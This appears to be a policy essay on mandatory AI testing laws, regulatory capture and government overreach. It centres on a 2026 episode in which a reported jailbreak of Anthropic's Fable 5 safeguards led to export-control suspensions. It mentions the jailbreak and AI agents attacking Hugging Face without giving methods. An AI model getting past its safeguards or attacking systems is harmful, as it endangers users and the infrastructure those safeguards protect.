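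In a back-check, a second evaluator would repeat some of the tests without warning. If the second evaluator repeated a fifth of the tests, and the first could gain $1 million by hiding a bad result, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $5 million to deter this. Two honest evaluators can also get different answers by chance, so officials would need enough repeated runs to tell chance from dishonesty.

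*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a larger role for private organisations because governments move too slowly and have too little money to keep up with AI. Companies would buy regulation from competing private regulators supervised by governments. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper and later co-founded Anthropic. He has since told a journalist that companies' incentives are "horrendously warped, including ours", which is a good reason not to let companies choose their regulators freely.

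Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government, independent funding for researchers, stricter ethics rules and better access for civil society groups. One expert told them that AI companies will be eager to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. A long ban on taking such jobs would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also deter the few people who understand the technology well enough to write the rules.

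### Whether capture is a reason to have no rules

Opponents are right to expect the largest developers to influence any testing law. But that is an argument against all such laws only if a captured law would be worse than no law. Meat packers got much of what they wanted from the 1906 meat inspection law, but that doesn't mean the country should have gone without inspectors. Tests required by a law that suited Anthropic could still reveal a dangerous model, whether it was Anthropic's or a competitor's.

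The danger also depends on what powers a company could capture. The power to approve models is the most valuable, because refusing or delaying a competitor's model can be worth billions of dollars to the company that keeps its customers as a result. A company has much less to gain from capturing a duty to test and report. That duty is easier to weaken, though, and a developer could then cite a weak test as proof that its model is safe. Supporters of mandatory evaluations should therefore treat the rules on who chooses and pays the evaluators as an essential part of the law. If a bill lets developers choose and pay their own evaluators, supporters have good reason to oppose it or insist on amendments.

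Regulatory capture can also prevent laws from passing. If companies spend $190 million on elections and Congress then does nothing, they may be as responsible for that outcome as for a law they wrote. An opponent of regulation who suspects capture only when Congress acts is applying Stigler's theory selectively, because industries sometimes want Congress to do nothing.

Federal preemption of state law could combine both dangers. A company might accept a mild federal test in exchange for getting rid of stricter state rules, and then take credit for supporting regulation. Comparing a developer's positions on the two versions of the FRONTIER Act can help test for this motive, because only the July bill would override stricter state laws. A developer that supports the tests in that bill but opposes the same tests in Trahan's revision probably cares more about avoiding state rules than about the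 tests.

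## Whether a narrow requirement stays narrow, and whether refusing one keeps the government out

Officials, like companies, could turn a testing law to their own ends, and many opponents of mandatory evaluations fear officials more. They predict that a duty to test models will become a power to forbid them, and then a way to put political pressure on developers. Ball thinks the government will try to control powerful models whether or not Congress passes a law, so people who distrust the government should help write one. Events in June 2026 partly tested both predictions.

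### From a test to a permit

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how a government review before release could grow:

1. The developer can't earn money from a new model until officials have finished with it.
2. Waiting is expensive, so the developer agrees to conditions that no law requires.
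3. The early conditions are sensible, such as safeguards against hacking.
4. A later administration inherits the same power and asks for something else, such as an explanation of why the model disagrees with federal policy.

This can happen without Congress passing a new law, but it starts with making developers wait to release their models. A developer that must test its model and report the results, but may release it in the meantime, has much less reason to give in.

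Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI in 2023. By his account, regulators designed these as light requirements that companies would meet after release, then began withholding approval until a model conformed to the government's "core socialist values". The example shows that a registration requirement can become a licensing requirement. It is weaker evidence about America, because China's government already censored the internet and its companies can't rely on independent courts.

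### Ball's fourth reason

Ball gave three reasons for making an exception for catastrophic risk: the scale of the harm, the state's duty of defence, and companies' weak incentives. In Hyperdimensional he adds a fourth and says it may be the most important. Once a model can be used as a weapon, the security agencies will see it as both a threat and an asset. They will want to control it, and if no law defines their role, they will use whatever powers they already have. In the worst case, they would keep the best models for themselves and the people they approve of, giving the state a new instrument of tyranny and depriving everyone else of the benefits.

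Ball says most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist. He thinks this delays the government a little at best, and leaves them with no influence when it acts. He would rather offer officials a limited role early, which he describes with the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference."

The last step is doubtful. An agency given a limited role may still want a larger one, and a testing law doesn't remove the agency's other powers unless Congress says so.

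#### A voluntary version

In May 2026, Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* proposed a way to test models without any new law. Developers would give CAISI any model with important new abilities two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model endangered vital networks, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others find and fix their weaknesses.

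This plan's great merit is that somebody would act on the results. But the legal trigger looks difficult to meet, because CISA's director would have to decide that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, and testing what a model can do doesn't show which attack is coming.

Ball and Frazier thought developers would agree to a voluntary system, partly because it was the most likely way to avoid a mandatory one. They also doubted that the president could force anyone to take part. They reviewed the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, and the laws on economic emergencies and communications, and found that none fitted well. They didn't discuss export controls.

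### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June made federal testing voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", but according to Tech Policy Press, both the May draft and the final order ruled that out.

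Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June.

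The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

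Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown.

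Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, to redeploy the model, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The two sides were already doing some of this work.

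#### What the two sides dispute

Most of the administration's account comes from unnamed officials in two Axios articles, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and *They screwed us* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later testified in public. Some of Anthropic's account also comes from unnamed people close to the company.

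| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June order | The government explicitly approved it |
| Warning on 12 June | Officials spent hours asking for the model's withdrawal | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes |
| Response to the jailbreak | The company dismissed the problem | It never refused to fix it |
| Basis for the controls | The government's own assessment of the risk | Verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak |
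| Earlier threat of controls | Made weeks before, over a foreign Mythos user with Chinese ties | It cut off that user without any such threat |

Anthropic has the better-documented case on how serious the jailbreak was. It says that several less capable models found the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had overreacted.

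Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is Anthropic's summary of their view, and officials may have had secret information about the risk. Still, the public evidence doesn't explain why Fable had to come down within hours.

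The legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including China and Russia, yet he restricted foreigners from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains a deeper problem, which is that showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as an export only if someone releases the technology itself, such as source code. Fable's users see its answers but never its weights. The government might reply that a rival can copy much of a model by collecting enough of its answers, but the government's own past rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

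Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence, his legal authority and his criteria for lifting the controls. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other public models had the same ability and who would decide when access could resume. Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, was one of the four. Kessler later confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require such a review.

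### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, and that there were 20 partners. In a memo, Altman wrote that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

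When OpenAI launched the limited version on 26 June, it called the arrangement voluntary but said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026). Reports based on unnamed sources suggest it was less voluntary. Tom's Hardware says Lutnick phoned Altman after OpenAI had already agreed to the delay and warned him not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI made many changes during the talks, though Altman didn't say what they were.

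The delay may have less to do with the Fable dispute than you would guess from the dates. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut down its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

### Cato's conclusion

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a July article for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the result a "licensing system in disguise" and argued that it was in some ways worse than an open one. Under a licensing statute, officials must give reasons, developers can appeal, and Congress decides what the agency may do. In June, nobody outside the government knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Londoño still thinks drug-style approval is a bad way to govern AI. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant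 risks and puts clear limits on regulators.

Londoño also claims that nothing had suggested the government might use export controls. Officials told Axios that they had threatened Anthropic with them weeks earlier, but a private threat would have given the rest of the industry no warning, so his complaint about unpredictability still holds. He is less convincing when he says an established process like the FDA's guarantees due process, because he also accuses the FDA of reviewing drugs for political reasons. A statute doesn't prevent abuse, though it does make abuse easier to see and to challenge in court.

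He has kept to this position. In October, Londoño argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies were as urgent as rules for the companies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written after the November elections, he saw an opening for "sensible, light-touch regulation", since any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. This is notable for a writer at a libertarian institute, although light-touch regulation needn't include mandatory tests.

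### Which prediction the episode supports

Refusing a testing law didn't keep the government out. Congress had passed no such law and the president had signed an order disclaiming licences, but officials still used a 2018 export statute to stop a model that was already on sale. Ball had predicted roughly this but still objected when it happened, calling the order "simply cartoonish" in a post quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

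Personal hostility may well have made the action against Anthropic harsher, but it can't explain why officials also held back GPT-5.6, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. In February the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A White House official denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls.

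The expansion argument also gets some support. Loesel, like Ball and Frazier, had recommended voluntary testing as the safe alternative to a mandate. Five weeks after his article appeared, the government used compulsion. Kessler then told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. A test isn't really voluntary if a company can skip it only by risking an export ban. Anthropic also made concessions while its products were off the market, much as Loesel's second step predicts. The known concessions all concerned security, so there is no sign yet of the political conditions he fears most.

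But the testing scheme didn't create the power that officials used. The agencies had until August to set up the process in the June order, and the controls followed a report from Amazon about a model that Anthropic had already released. No legal duty to test existed, so the episode can't show whether one would have expanded.

An opponent of regulation can reasonably reply to Ball that if the trouble came from a vague export law, Congress could narrow that law. Doing so would take a statute, but one that restrains officials and requires nothing of developers. The events of June support limits on the government much more directly than they support mandatory tests. Ball's best answer is that, in the year AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress is unlikely to take an emergency power away from the security agencies without giving the government another way to learn about dangerous models.

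#### Weighing the two dangers

Suppose, for illustration, that without a statute officials would block one major release in five for 18 days, an average delay of 3.6 days per release. A narrow statute that halved this delay would save 1.8 days per release, but a 10% chance of it turning into a compulsory 30-day wait for every model would add an average of 3 days. On these figures the opponents are right, because the statute would reduce the average delay only if the chance of such growth were below 6% (1.8 ÷ 30).

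Ball, however, worries about something much worse than an 18-day ban. If the statute also lowered the chance of a year-long government monopoly on a new model by just one percentage point, it would save another 3.65 days on average, resulting in a net saving. The calculation also leaves out any disaster that the tests prevent and the harm to customers when a product they depend on suddenly disappears. A 30-day wait that everyone can plan for may well do less harm than an unexpected 18-day ban.

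### Whether other narrow rules have grown

Opponents' best example of a narrow requirement expanding is American drug law, which grew from inspections into full approval. But that took from 1906 to 1962, and the last step came after the thalidomide disaster. If disasters drive the growth of regulation, refusing a modest rule early won't prevent a heavier one later, and might bring it on by making a disaster more likely.

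Recent American rules on AI have often shrunk. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of frontier models to share their safety tests with the government, and President Trump cancelled it within hours of returning to office. After the veto of SB 1047, California passed SB 53, which required much less. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). The frontier laws in California and New York are too new to show a trend.

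Opponents can point to Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which proposed new duties before anyone had voted on the bill. The July text's ban on lowering the thresholds would stop an agency from gradually extending the law to smaller firms, but it couldn't stop a later Congress from doing so.

Narrow rules change with whoever holds power and don't reliably expand. This should worry both developers who want a light rule to stay light and supporters of testing who want it to last.

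### Safeguards in the competing proposals

A practical way to compare the proposals in Congress is to ask whether each safeguard would have made a difference in the events of June.

| Safeguard | Export controls of June 2026 | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may release once a deadline passes | None | American AI Security Act, after 30 days or up to 60; the FRONTIER Act requires no wait |
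| Judge must approve a halt first | None; Commerce acted alone | Anthropic's draft |
| Appeal | Ordinary lawsuits | FRONTIER Act, with a hearing and then the courts; Senate negotiators' plan |
| Expiry date | None made public | FRONTIER Act, whose orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless renewed |
| Limits to named risks | A military-intelligence rule, without details | FRONTIER Act, American AI Security Act, Anthropic's draft |
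| Published standards | None | Cantwell's framework, through NIST |
| No halts by other officials | None | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft |

An expiry date would not have shortened the Fable suspension, which would have fitted inside a single 45-day order under the FRONTIER Act. The hearing would have helped Anthropic more, because the Secretary would have had to justify his decision. The limit on risks would also have helped, because a jailbreak that gave users little more than other models already offered would be hard to present as a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition.

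Requiring a judge's approval is the strongest protection against a hasty or vindictive order. Baker Botts notes that under Anthropic's draft bill, every federal agency except the Commerce Department would lose the power to suspend a model, and that no publicly reported incident has yet caused harm on the scale the bill requires. Waiting for approval would delay the response to a real danger. The delay should usually be short, because American judges can grant temporary orders within hours, but a judge would need access to secret evidence and some help understanding it.

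A release deadline protects developers from a slow agency but not a hostile one. The NSA, which would run the tests under the American AI Security Act, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The deadline also does little for developers if another official can ban the model the day after its release. Congress would have to say explicitly that the new procedure replaces export controls and similar powers as a way to block a model within the United States. This matters even for the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce, who would issue its emergency orders, also controls exports.

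Published standards are the least developed safeguard. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. Officials could use such a scale to explain their decisions, but they should have others check it, since the companies drafting it would also be judged by it.

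None of these safeguards covers informal requests from officials. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a developer that sells to federal agencies and needs export licences will find such requests hard to refuse, whatever its legal rights. Officials could still apply pressure, but would have to defend it, if Congress required them to put any request to delay a model in writing and report it to a committee within a few days.
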